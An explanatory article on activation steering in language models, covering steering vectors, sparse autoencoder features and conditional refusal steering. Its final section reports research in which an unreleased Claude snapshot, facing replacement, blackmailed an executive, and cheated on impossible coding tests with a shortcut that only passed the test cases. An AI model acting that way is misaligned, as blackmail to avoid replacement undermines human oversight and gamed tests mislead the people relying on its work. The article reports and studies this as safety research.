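# Global control signals in neural networks: activation steering and neuromodulation

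## What is a global control signal in a neural network?

A global control signal is a simple signal that acts across much of a neural network and changes how the network handles its inputs. In language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the best-studied kind is the steering vector. This is a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to the model's internal state while it runs, for example, to make its text more cheerful or have it refuse fewer requests. Animals have a rough counterpart in neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how many neurons respond to other signals. Their effects last from a few hundred milliseconds to several minutes, usually longer than ordinary transmission between neurons.

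### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network consists of simple units that all do much the same calculation. A unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common textbook example is a function that replaces negative totals with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which normally stay the same afterwards. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output, change with the input.

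A person can therefore intervene by changing either the network's weights or its activations. A change to the weights affects every later input until somebody reverses it, while a change to the activations lasts only as long as the person keeps applying it. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review from the standpoint of control engineering, counts this reversibility among the advantages of steering over editing the model.

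The units sit in layers, and most large language models arrange their layers in a design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Every token position then keeps its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a running sum. With their notation shortened, the vector at one position after layer ℓ is

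h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector for the token, and each layer adds two terms. The a terms come from attention, which carries information between positions. For example, at the word "it", attention can bring in information about the noun that "it" stands for. The m terms come from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary units that works on each position separately. The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size before a layer uses it.

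Steering depends on each layer adding its output to the stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them removes it. They also saw hints that some units remove things by adding the negative of an earlier contribution. A vector added from outside persists in the same way. If an experimenter adds one to the output of layer 10 in a 48-layer model, it becomes part of the input to the remaining 38 layers.

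### Properties as directions

According to Elhage and colleagues, residual stream vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A vector with 1,600 entries is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space. Steering is based on the idea that some properties of text vary along such lines, so moving the point one way would make the text more positive and moving it the other way would make it more negative.

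The standard example comes from word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) begins with a 2013 finding that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". Adding one "male to female" vector to "king" therefore gives a vector near "queen".

In a language model, the same idea gives a way to measure a property and a way to change it. Let φ be a direction of length 1 that represents the property, and h an activation vector. The dot product φ·h, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how strongly the property is present. Adding cφ to h raises that measure by exactly c, because φ·(h + cφ) = φ·h + c, and leaves the part of h perpendicular to φ unchanged. The direction need not match any single entry of the vector. Elhage and colleagues point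 out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that connect to it, would not change the model's behavior. Models also seem to store more directions than the vector has dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

How well the idea holds depends a good deal on what one measures. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75% on a test of analogies like the king and queen one but below 30% on a larger test. In another study, researchers took a small model trained on records of the board game Othello and tried to recover the board from its activations with a linear probe, a classifier that can detect only directions. The probe told black stones from white with 62 to 75% accuracy, and the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The activations did contain directions for the stones, but these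 encoded whether a stone belonged to the current player, while researchers had first looked for its colour.

Some properties have no single direction. For instance, several transformers represent the days of the week in a circle. Barez and colleagues call the linear picture a useful approximation rather than a universal law, which seems about right. Lee and colleagues warn that a probe can show that a property is readable from the activations without showing that the model uses that direction to produce its output. This matters directly for steering, and testing whether the model uses the direction requires intervening on the activations and observing what changes.

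### What makes a signal global

A global control signal has few dimensions compared with what it controls, reaches many units or token positions, and changes how the network processes its inputs instead of supplying their content. A signal can have each of these properties to a greater or lesser degree.

GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, shows how much smaller a global control signal can be than the activity it controls. The model has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per position, so for a 19-token prompt the residual stream takes on 19 × 48 × 1,600 = 1,459,200 values, counted once per layer. A steering vector for this model has 1,600 entries, and once those are fixed, only the steering strength, a single number, is left to set. But the term "steering vector" is also used for larger signals. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses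 it for a method that learns a separate vector for every layer and position. In the paper's GPT-2 XL illustration, all 1,459,200 numbers are free, so the signal is hardly simpler than the activity it controls.

Control signals also vary in reach. The simplest version, which *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) calls constant steering, adds the same vector at one chosen layer at every step of generation. Although this is only one layer out of dozens, every new token passes through it. The narrower method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes the difference between the activations for two short prompts and adds it only at the token positions where those prompts line up with the user's.

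A vector added at a single layer and position can still have a wide effect, because later layers receive it and attention carries information from it to later positions. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) reports how well an added vector made a small GPT-2 model reproduce a given sentence, using BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording that here runs from 0 to 100. Adding the vector in layer 6 scored 100 at all positions and 99.80 at the first position alone. Adding it at the very end, where the model turns its final vector into scores for words and no layers remain to process it, scored only 6.72 even at all positions. Adding it at the very start also did poorly, at 33.99, so the number of remaining layers can't be the whole explanation. For most purposes, then, it makes sense to judge how global a signal is by what it affects as well as by where it is added.

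The same sentence experiments show why processing and content must be distinguished carefully. Subramani and co-workers, who coined the term "steering vector", originally required a sentence's steering vector to make the model produce exactly that sentence. In earlier work with an older type of language model, such vectors could store even random strings of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. A vector like that is a compressed message, so it isn't a control signal by the definition above.

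The researchers then moved on to concepts. They averaged the vectors for positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and added the result at various strengths. Starting from "the desserts were very bland", strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 changed nothing, while 1.5 and 2.0 gave "the desserts were very tasty", which reverses the opinion but keeps the subject. This is much closer to control, because one difference vector can be used on many sentences without supplying their subject matter.

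Some evidence also suggests that good steering vectors carry more than the gist of their source text. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the steering method fixed and varied only the text and position that supplied the activations, across three models and four task families. The strongest signals came from moments when the model was about to produce or continue the target behaviour. The presence of that behaviour in the source text did not by itself explain success. This fits the idea that the vectors signal what to do next, although it doesn't rule out that they also carry some of the text's content.

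A direction that represents a topic meets the definition only in part. Lee and colleagues mention one in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening it pushes the model's output towards the bridge. It has one setting and wide reach, but it also supplies a subject. A written instruction at the top of a conversation has a similar problem: it can affect everything that follows, but the model takes it in as more text. Sampling temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of the next word more or less random, is a single number that applies at every position. It doesn't meet the definition because it acts after the last layer and so doesn't change how the model processes the current input.

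### Adding, multiplying and changing weights

A signal can act on a network by adding to activations, by multiplying them, or by rescaling weights. Multiplication goes by the name of gain. The difference already shows in a single unit with output

y = max(0, g(w·x + b))

where x is the input, w the weights, b an added amount and g the gain. The max sets any negative result to zero. Take two inputs, one with w·x = 1 and one with w·x = −1.

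| Setting | Output when w·x = 1 | Output when w·x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 1, b = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g = 1, b = 2 | 3 | 1 |
| g = 2, b = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| g = 1, b = 2, weights doubled | 4 | 0 |

Adding 2 raises the first output from 1 to 3. More importantly, it raises the second from 0 to 1, so an input that previously produced nothing now gets through. Doubling the gain amplifies the first output but leaves the second at zero, because twice a negative number is still negative.

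A steering vector acts on the units of a later MLP block as b does here. Ignoring normalisation, adding a vector v to the input x of a unit with weights w changes its sum to w·(x + v) = w·x + w·v, where w·v is the same for every x. This shift is large and positive if the unit's weights line up with v, zero if they are at right angles to it, and negative if they point the other way. One vector therefore moves the thresholds of many units at once, some up and some down. A negative shift can silence a unit, as in the example when b = −2 and g = 1, where both inputs give zero.

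The effect of the addition depends on whether it comes before or after the cut-off at zero. *NeuMoSync* (2026) describes a network for continual learning (learning one task after another) that adds a term to each unit's output after computing it. In the example above, that would give 3 and 2. The unit puts out an extra 2 whatever its input, so the gap between the two outputs stays at 1. The paper compares this term to background brain activity that neuromodulators influence, but stresses that the comparison is only illustrative.

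Gain has a milder effect than addition on the unit itself, but amplification in one layer can let inputs through in the next. Suppose a second unit takes the first unit's output with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1.5. The second unit outputs 0 when the first outputs 1, but it outputs 0.5 when gain raises the first unit's output to 2.

Stoehr and colleagues compared the two operations in language models. Their scaling method multiplies the activation vector at each location by 1 + βα, where α is a number learned for that location and β sets the overall strength. Depending on the sign and size of βα, this strengthens, weakens or reverses the existing activation. It cannot introduce a missing direction, because if φ·h is zero, any multiple of it is also zero. They tested the method on two artificial tasks, including one where the prompt contained a false statement ("The capital of Germany is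 Paris") that contradicted what the model had learned in training. Scaling did about as well as adding vectors, both at switching the answer and at leaving other words unaffected. For GPT-2 XL and the 19-token prompt, scaling needs 912 numbers, while adding vectors needs 1,459,200. The tasks were a fairly easy test, though, because the model only had to choose between two candidate answers and could probably have produced either one without intervention.

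Rescaling a unit's weights is similar to changing its gain, but not identical. With b = 0, doubling the weights gives the same outputs as doubling the gain. With b = 2, doubling the weights gives 4 and 0. The second output returns to 0 because the input's doubled sum of −2 cancels the added 2. For one unit, doubling the weights also gives the same sum as doubling the incoming activation. However, a doubled activation affects every unit that receives it, whereas doubled weights affect only one unit, on every input, until someone restores them.

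People mostly change a network's weights by training it further, and some of the effects of training can be described as changes in gain and threshold. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied two unwanted behaviours in language models, getting stuck in repetition and sycophancy (going along with whatever the user believes). They approximate the probability of the behaviour as σ(β·(z + τ)), where z locates the model's internal state in a small space linked to the behaviour, τ is a threshold, β is a readout whose size acts as a gain, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the single unit above, with σ in place of the cut-off. Training on example answers tended to move the small space. Training on rewards mostly left the space where it was and changed the gain, the threshold, or how often the model's states fell in the relevant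 part of the space. The formula is only a local approximation and the study covered only two behaviours, but the result suggests that a good deal of behaviour can change while the underlying directions stay the same.

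## How is a steering vector made and applied?

Researchers usually make a steering vector by running a model on two sets of texts, one with some property and one without it, and subtracting one set's average activation from the other's. Making and applying the vector requires reading and changing the model's activations while it runs, so outsiders can do this only with models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

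### The basic procedure

Making a steering vector starts with contrasting examples. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) takes them from multiple-choice questions. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with A for yes and B for no. To get a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or change, the researchers made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the corrigible answer and the other in the letter of the opposite answer. Because the copies differ only in that letter, the topic and wording largely cancel when the model's activations for one copy are subtracted from those for the other.

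The letters don't cancel within a pair. Panickssery and colleagues could separate the activations by letter whatever the behaviour. If A were always the corrigible answer, the vector would partly represent the letter A, so it's important to vary which letter marks the corrigible answer across questions.

The next step is to run the model on each text and save the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position. Panickssery and colleagues used the position of the answer letter. For refusal, *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes saving the activation at the last token of the prompt, for prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. With a⁺ for an activation with the property, a⁻ for its counterpart without it, and n pairs, the difference of means is

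v = (1/n) · [(a₁⁺ − a₁⁻) + … + (aₙ⁺ − aₙ⁻)]

Suppose each activation has only three entries, the activations with the property are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), and their counterparts without it are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0). The averages are (2, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0), so v = (1, 1, 0). Subtracting pair by pair gives (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which also average to (1, 1, 0). Neither pair gives this vector by itself, because the first entry of the difference is 2 for one pair and 0 for the other. Real activations have thousands of entries, and many of their differences vary between pairs in this way, which is the main reason for using hundreds of pairs.

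To steer the model, one adds the vector to new activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. For a new activation h = (1, 0, 2), a strength of 1 gives (2, 1, 2) and a strength of 3 gives (4, 3, 2). The third entry stays at 2 because v is zero there. The dot product with v, used as a measure of the property, is 1 before steering, 3 at a strength of 1 and 7 at a strength of 3. Both examples with the property have a dot product of 4, while those without it have 1 and 3. A strength of 1 therefore only matches the higher of the two examples without the property, and a strength of 3 gives a value well above all four examples. A strength of 1.5 would give exactly 4. In a real model, nobody can tell in advance whether matching the examples will produce the right behaviour, so people choose the strength by testing.

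### Choosing the layer, positions and strength

Researchers also choose the layer by testing. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models, adding and subtracting each vector and measuring the effect on 50 questions they had set aside. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the smaller model, which has 32 layers, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. Plots of the activations partly explain this. For refusal, the two kinds of example overlapped at layer 9 of the smaller model and separated at layer 10. Across the behaviours, this separation appeared about a third of the way through the network.

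The best layer varies from vector to vector, though. In the 2023 paper *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues tested a vector for weddings at all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. For each layer, they generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" and counted those that used words such as "bride" or "marriage". Without steering, about 2% did. Steering at the first layer already raised that share, and steering at layer 6 raised it the most, to more than 90%.

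Researchers also choose which token positions to steer. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every position after the user's prompt, which leaves the prompt's activations unchanged. Others change every position, including the prompt. If someone steers several layers at once, a change in an early layer alters what later layers receive. Zou, Phan and colleagues warn in *Representation Engineering* (2023) that this can weaken vectors computed beforehand. For vectors that depend on the input, they change the earliest layer first, then compute the vector for the next one, and so on.

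Strengths from different papers are hard to compare. Turner and colleagues give 3 to 15 as typical, while Panickssery and colleagues mostly used 1 or 2, positive or negative. Only the product αv matters, so doubling the vector and halving the strength changes nothing. Some researchers therefore rescale v to length 1 first, but the same strength is still a larger relative change in a model with smaller activations.

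What the tests measure matters a good deal, because the strongest setting usually isn't the best. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made the text worse, according to both human readers and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that they used as a judge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, build this into the score. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the target concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. They combine the ratings with the harmonic mean:

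score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a strength that fills the answer with the concept but ruins the grammar scores zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues sampled ten instructions, chose the best strength on half of them, and reported the score on the other half. Using the same instructions for both steps would inflate the score, because some of the many strengths tried would do well on them partly by luck.

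### How the method developed

Steering grew out of work on controlling text by changing activations. The Plug and Play Language Model of 2019 used a separate classifier to adjust the activations during generation. This required repeated forward passes, which run the model from input to output, and backward passes, which calculate how the activations should change to improve the result and need much more memory.

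Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, moved this expensive work to before generation. For each target sentence x, they started from a random vector z and adjusted it by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, to maximise

log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}, z)

The search for a steering vector z maximizes the log probability that the model assigns to a target sentence, token by token, when z is added to the model's activations. The search was run from eight random starts for each of 64 sentences from books, to check that the results didn't depend on the starting point. For 63 of the sentences, all eight vectors reproduced the sentence perfectly. In a smaller test, the average of a sentence's eight vectors also reproduced it almost perfectly.

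The restaurant-review experiment, which changed "bland" desserts to "tasty" ones, used averages of these sentence vectors. It needed only 100 reviews of each kind, and results stayed competitive with as few as 10. Subramani later described this as the first proposal of difference-of-means steering. That seems fair, though the averages were over optimised vectors, each found by its own search. The vectors could also damage the text. At a strength of 1.5, the negative direction turned "the taste is excellent!" into repetitive text about bitter taste, although a strength of 2 gave "the taste is unpleasant."

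In 2023, Turner and colleagues made steering vectors without the search. Their method, described in a paper later retitled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracts the activations for one prompt, such as "Hate", from those for another, such as "Love", after padding them to equal length. This takes two forward passes and no labelled data. Adding the activations for "Love" alone worked less well. However, a vector made from a single pair also includes anything else that differs between the two prompts. In the small example, the first pair alone would have given (2, 1, 0) and the second (0, 1, 0). Panickssery and colleagues report that the method doesn't work consistently across behaviours or hold up well when the prompts change.

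Around the same time, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed a more selective version to make a model more truthful. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work separately. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of every head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3%. They then shifted only the best heads, usually 48 of them:

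head output′ = head output + ασθ

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. α therefore sets the size of the shift in standard deviations, so a head whose activations vary more along θ gets a larger shift.

The main score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. This kept a model from getting full marks by answering "I have no comment" to everything, a reply that stronger steering made more common. The unsteered model scored 30.5%. Shifting all heads raised the score to 35.4%, and shifting only the selected ones raised it to 42.3%. The added vectors are the same for every input, so one can store their sum in each layer's bias. This small edit to the weights steers the model permanently with almost no extra computation.

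In October 2023, Zou and colleagues proposed a wider programme called representation engineering. They divided it into reading (finding a direction for a concept) and control (changing activations along that direction). The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) uses the same division. To find a direction, Zou and colleagues either asked the model how much of a concept a text contained, or compared its activations when it was told to show a behaviour with its activations on a reference prompt. Typically 5 to 128 examples were enough. They applied the approach to honesty, emotion, power-seeking and several other concepts. They warned that a direction that works well for reading may not work well for control.

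Another method computes a new vector for every input by running the model on that input with two opposite prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. In tests, this was much stronger than a fixed vector, but it requires extra runs for each input. The signal is also less simple, because the vector can carry information about the particular input.

Panickssery and colleagues (2024, often cited as Rimsky et al.) combined several of these ideas. They kept Turner's simple addition to the residual stream but used hundreds of pairs instead of one. They did not search for particular attention heads, and they tested the vectors on chat models that had already had safety training. The seven behaviours they studied included hallucination, sycophancy and an interest in survival. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. By 2025, ready-made software was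 available for this kind of steering. For example, *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), a Python toolkit, provides data for several behaviours and lets users make and apply a vector in a few lines of code.

### Other ways to find a direction

Dialz can use the difference of means, but its default is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, which may not be the direction that best distinguishes that set from another. Wu and colleagues test a version that uses only the examples with the property. In the small example, these are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). After subtracting their average, PCA finds the direction (1, −1, 0), which captures how the two examples differ instead of what they share and is at right angles to the difference of means.

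Applying PCA to the pair differences makes more sense, but standard PCA first subtracts their average, which is exactly the steering vector. In the example, this leaves (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), so the method returns (1, 0, 0). When Zou and colleagues compare prompts for a behaviour with reference prompts, they avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The example then gives −(2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which become (−1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) after subtracting their average, so PCA returns the correct direction, (1, 1, 0). The formula in Dialz doesn't subtract the average, and gives roughly (0.85, 0.53, 0). PCA also doesn't determine which end of the line means more of the property, so some labelled examples are needed to set the sign. With good data these details may matter little. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which difference of means and PCA gave similar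 vectors.

A trained probe is another source of directions. It estimates the probability that an activation h has the property as σ(θ·h), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The learned weights θ can serve as a steering vector. Recursive Feature Machines, a more elaborate kind of trained predictor, can also supply directions. Li and colleagues compared steering directions on LLaMA-7B, choosing the best strength for each. The probe's direction scored 34.8%, the difference of means 42.3%, and a random direction 31.2%.

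The direction trained to separate true from false is worse than the difference of means at moving the model from one to the other, probably because detecting a property and producing it are different tasks. Suppose the first entry of an activation contains the property plus some unrelated fluctuation, while the second contains only the fluctuation. A probe can detect the property perfectly by subtracting the second entry from the first, so it learns (1, −1). Steering with that vector also pushes down the second entry, which has nothing to do with the property. The fluctuation averages out in the difference of means, which gives (1, 0).

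One can also train the vector directly on the model's output. Wu and colleagues describe a supervised steering vector that maximises the probability of a set of example responses while the model stays fixed. The objective resembles that of Subramani and colleagues, but one vector now serves many responses. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction w both to detect a concept and to produce it. During training, it computes max(0, h·w) at every token, averages the k largest values, and adds w multiplied by that average. Training can find directions that averaging activations misses, but it needs backward passes and enough varied examples to avoid overfitting.

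### Sparse autoencoder features

With all these methods, someone has to choose a property and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead finds thousands of candidate directions from unlabelled activations. It's a small network that turns an activation into a much longer vector with few non-zero entries, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

z = f(hW_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

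The function f sets small or negative entries to zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes SAEs that minimise the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty for each non-zero entry of z. Each entry of z is a feature, and its row in W_dec is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. This row can serve as a steering vector. The matching column of W_enc is less suitable because, like the probe, it is used to detect the feature. Because z is longer than h, an SAE can have more features than the activation has dimensions, which is how SAEs try to deal with superposition.

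Steering with a feature often means fixing its value, which researchers call clamping. One computes z, replaces the entry for the chosen feature with α, rebuilds the activation, and adds back whatever the SAE failed to rebuild in the first place. Most of this cancels. If d is the feature's row in W_dec and z_f was its original value, the result is

h′ = h + (α − z_f)d

Clamping therefore amounts to adding a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. It adds the vector at full strength when the feature is absent, adds nothing when the feature is already at α, and reduces the feature when it is above α.

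The hard part is choosing the feature. People usually label features by the texts that activate them, but a feature that responds to text about baseball may not make the model write about baseball. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores these two roles separately. It first finds the words a feature would favour if its direction were passed straight to the model's final step. The feature's input score measures how well those words match the text that activates it, and its output score measures how well they match its effect on generated text. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

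This helps to explain a dispute about whether SAEs work well for steering. Wu and colleagues found that they weren't competitive in AxBench, where difference of means did better. Jørgensen and Hansen think the test was partly unfair. They matched features to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, dropped features with low output scores, and chose the strength separately for each feature. On Gemma 2, their selected features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but worse than prompting. Much of the earlier weakness therefore seems to have come from the choice of features and strengths, though the improved result depends on a lot of selection.

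*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing features only by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour is suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Features that point in a similar direction to a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, which is consistent with the known tendency of SAEs to split one concept among several features.

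Having to select features this way removes some of the original appeal of SAEs, because the labelled examples used to choose them could also be used to compute a difference of means. The two methods can also be combined. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) takes the difference of means between the z vectors of one language and those of all others, on the grounds that this separates the languages more cleanly. Multiplying this difference by W_dec converts it into an ordinary steering vector. *LangFIR* (2026) also steers a model's language with SAE features, but finds them from text in a single language, which reduces the need for contrasting data.

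### Other ways to apply a direction

Adding a fixed vector is still the standard operation, but it changes every activation by the same amount, even those that need no change. The alternatives mostly make the change depend on the activation. The table shows them applied to the earlier example, with h = (1, 0, 2) and v = (1, 1, 0).

| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add, strength 1 | h + v | (2, 1, 2) |
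| Subtract, strength 1 | h − v | (0, −1, 2) |
| Remove by projection | h − (h·v / v·v)v | (0.5, −0.5, 2) |
| Push further the same way | h + sign(h·v)v | (2, 1, 2) |
| Double the activation | 2h | (2, 0, 4) |
| Conceptor | Ch | (0.78, 0.11, 0) |

Projection removes exactly the activation's component along v. The result in the table has a dot product of zero with v, whereas subtraction overshoots to −1. Zou and colleagues use projection both for control and to test whether a model needs a direction for some behaviour, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. They also use the fourth operation, which strengthens the activation's existing component along v, whether positive or negative. For h = (1, 0, 2) it gives the same result as addition, but if h had a negative dot product with v, the operation would move it further from v.

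Doubling the activation is a simple case of activation scaling, which Stoehr and colleagues compared with adding vectors. In the example, it also doubles the third entry, which is unrelated to v, and leaves the second at zero. The researchers' learned multipliers can be more selective because they are trained to switch the model's answer, leave the probabilities of other words alone, and stay close to 1 at most locations, so the activations there hardly change. On new prompts, the added vectors lost more of their effect than the multipliers did, probably because the vectors had many more numbers to fit. Retraining the vectors also gave different directions each time. A fixed set of multipliers only fits prompts of one length, so a later version in the same paper computes each multiplier from the activation itself.

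A conceptor works with several directions at once. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 for another kind of network, and *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) proposes them as an improvement on addition. The standard definition starts with R, the average over the example activations of each activation multiplied by its own transpose. The conceptor is the matrix

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

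where I is the identity matrix and a sets how much gets through. Along each principal direction of R, the conceptor multiplies an activation by s/(s + a⁻²), where s is the examples' average squared size in that direction. Directions that the examples use heavily pass almost unchanged, and directions they never use disappear. For the two examples with the property and a = 1, the factor is 8/9 along (1, 1, 0), 2/3 along (1, −1, 0), and zero for the third entry. This shows both the attraction and the risk. The conceptor keeps the whole region where the examples lie instead of a single line, but it also deletes the third entry of h, which may have held something the model needed. Conceptors and activation scaling seem to be less common in work from 2025 and 2026 than addition, projection and SAE features. Another recent alternative, in *Angular Steering* (2025), rotates the activation instead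 of adding to it.

Steering can also be switched on only when it's needed. Ordinary refusal vectors make a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) therefore uses two vectors, a behaviour vector v that produces refusal and a condition vector c that detects the relevant kind of request. In outline, the rule is

h′ = h + αv if the similarity between h and c passes a threshold; otherwise h′ = h

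Suppose c = (0, 0, 1), similarity is measured by the dot product, and steering happens above a threshold of 1. The activation (1, 0, 2) is steered because its dot product with c is 2, while (1, 0, 0) is unchanged because its dot product is 0. The user has to choose the threshold and whether to steer above or below it, and the paper reports that results are very sensitive to such settings. A poor refusal vector can also cause inconsistent refusals even when the condition is detected correctly.

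*AlphaSteer* addresses the same problem without a threshold. It replaces the fixed vector with a matrix multiplied by the activation, and chooses the matrix so that activations from harmless prompts fall in or near its null space, the set of vectors that the matrix turns into zero. Harmless prompts then receive almost no steering. This still depends on having harmless examples that resemble what users will ask.

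## How much control does steering give, compared with prompting and fine-tuning?

Steering can change a model's behaviour substantially, including towards things its developers trained it to avoid. But when researchers have compared the methods on the same task, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples) have usually worked better than steering. Steering's main advantage is bringing out behaviour that a model won't show when asked, which makes it more useful for testing models than for everyday control.

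### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic has published a detailed demonstration on one of its own commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories (12 on each of 100 topics) in which a character experiences that emotion, or about 205,000 stories in total. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear.

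The vector for an emotion e is

v_e = m_e − m̄

where m_e is the average activation for stories about e and m̄ is the average across all the emotions. This is a difference of means in which the other emotions serve as the contrast, so anything the stories have in common, such as being about a character, cancels out. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, although their findings were much the same without this step.

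The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, the prompts differed only in how much Tylenol the user said they had taken. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

To see whether the vectors also affect choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered half of the activities by adding an emotion vector in the middle layers at the tokens describing them, with a strength of 0.5 relative to the average length of the residual stream vector. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points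 on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises the steered activity's chance of being chosen over an equally preferred one from 50% to about 77%. That's a large effect, but formatting tables was 791 points ahead of defrauding the elderly. Steering at this strength could therefore tip a close choice much more easily than it could make the model prefer fraud.

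In the blackmail test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Strong steering with "desperate" raised this to 72%, while steering with "calm" lowered it.

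These figures come from an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released. The released model rarely blackmails people, according to Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). So the experiment measured how far the vectors could push a model that already blackmailed people fairly often, and their effect on the released model may be much smaller.

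Other vectors had less predictable effects. Moderate steering with "anger" made blackmail more common, but at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Someone who wanted a less aggressive assistant might well have tried making it less nervous, so a vector's name isn't always a good guide to its effects.

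Steering with "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on coding tasks, and steering with "calm" made it cheat less often. The tasks had requirements the model couldn't meet honestly, but tests it could pass with a trick. In one, it had to sum lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. After its honest attempt proved too slow, it wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists and wouldn't work for lists without it.

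Subtracting "calm" increased cheating and produced capitalised outbursts in the model's reasoning. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but some of the reasoning still read as composed and methodical. In those cases, someone reading only the text could not have told that anything had changed inside the model.

### A lasting mood or a passing signal?

The emotion vectors mostly track the passage Claude is currently reading or writing. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may go back to tracking Claude's own situation once the story ends. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active as the model read the executive's pleading emails. It rose again as the model reasoned about how little time it had left, then returned to normal once the model resumed ordinary emails.

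Sofroniew and colleagues also used eight prompts, such as a cheerful plan to drive all night without sleep, in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in a good reply. The vectors' values just before the reply predicted their values in the reply (a correlation of 0.87) but had little relation to their values at the end of the user's message (0.11).

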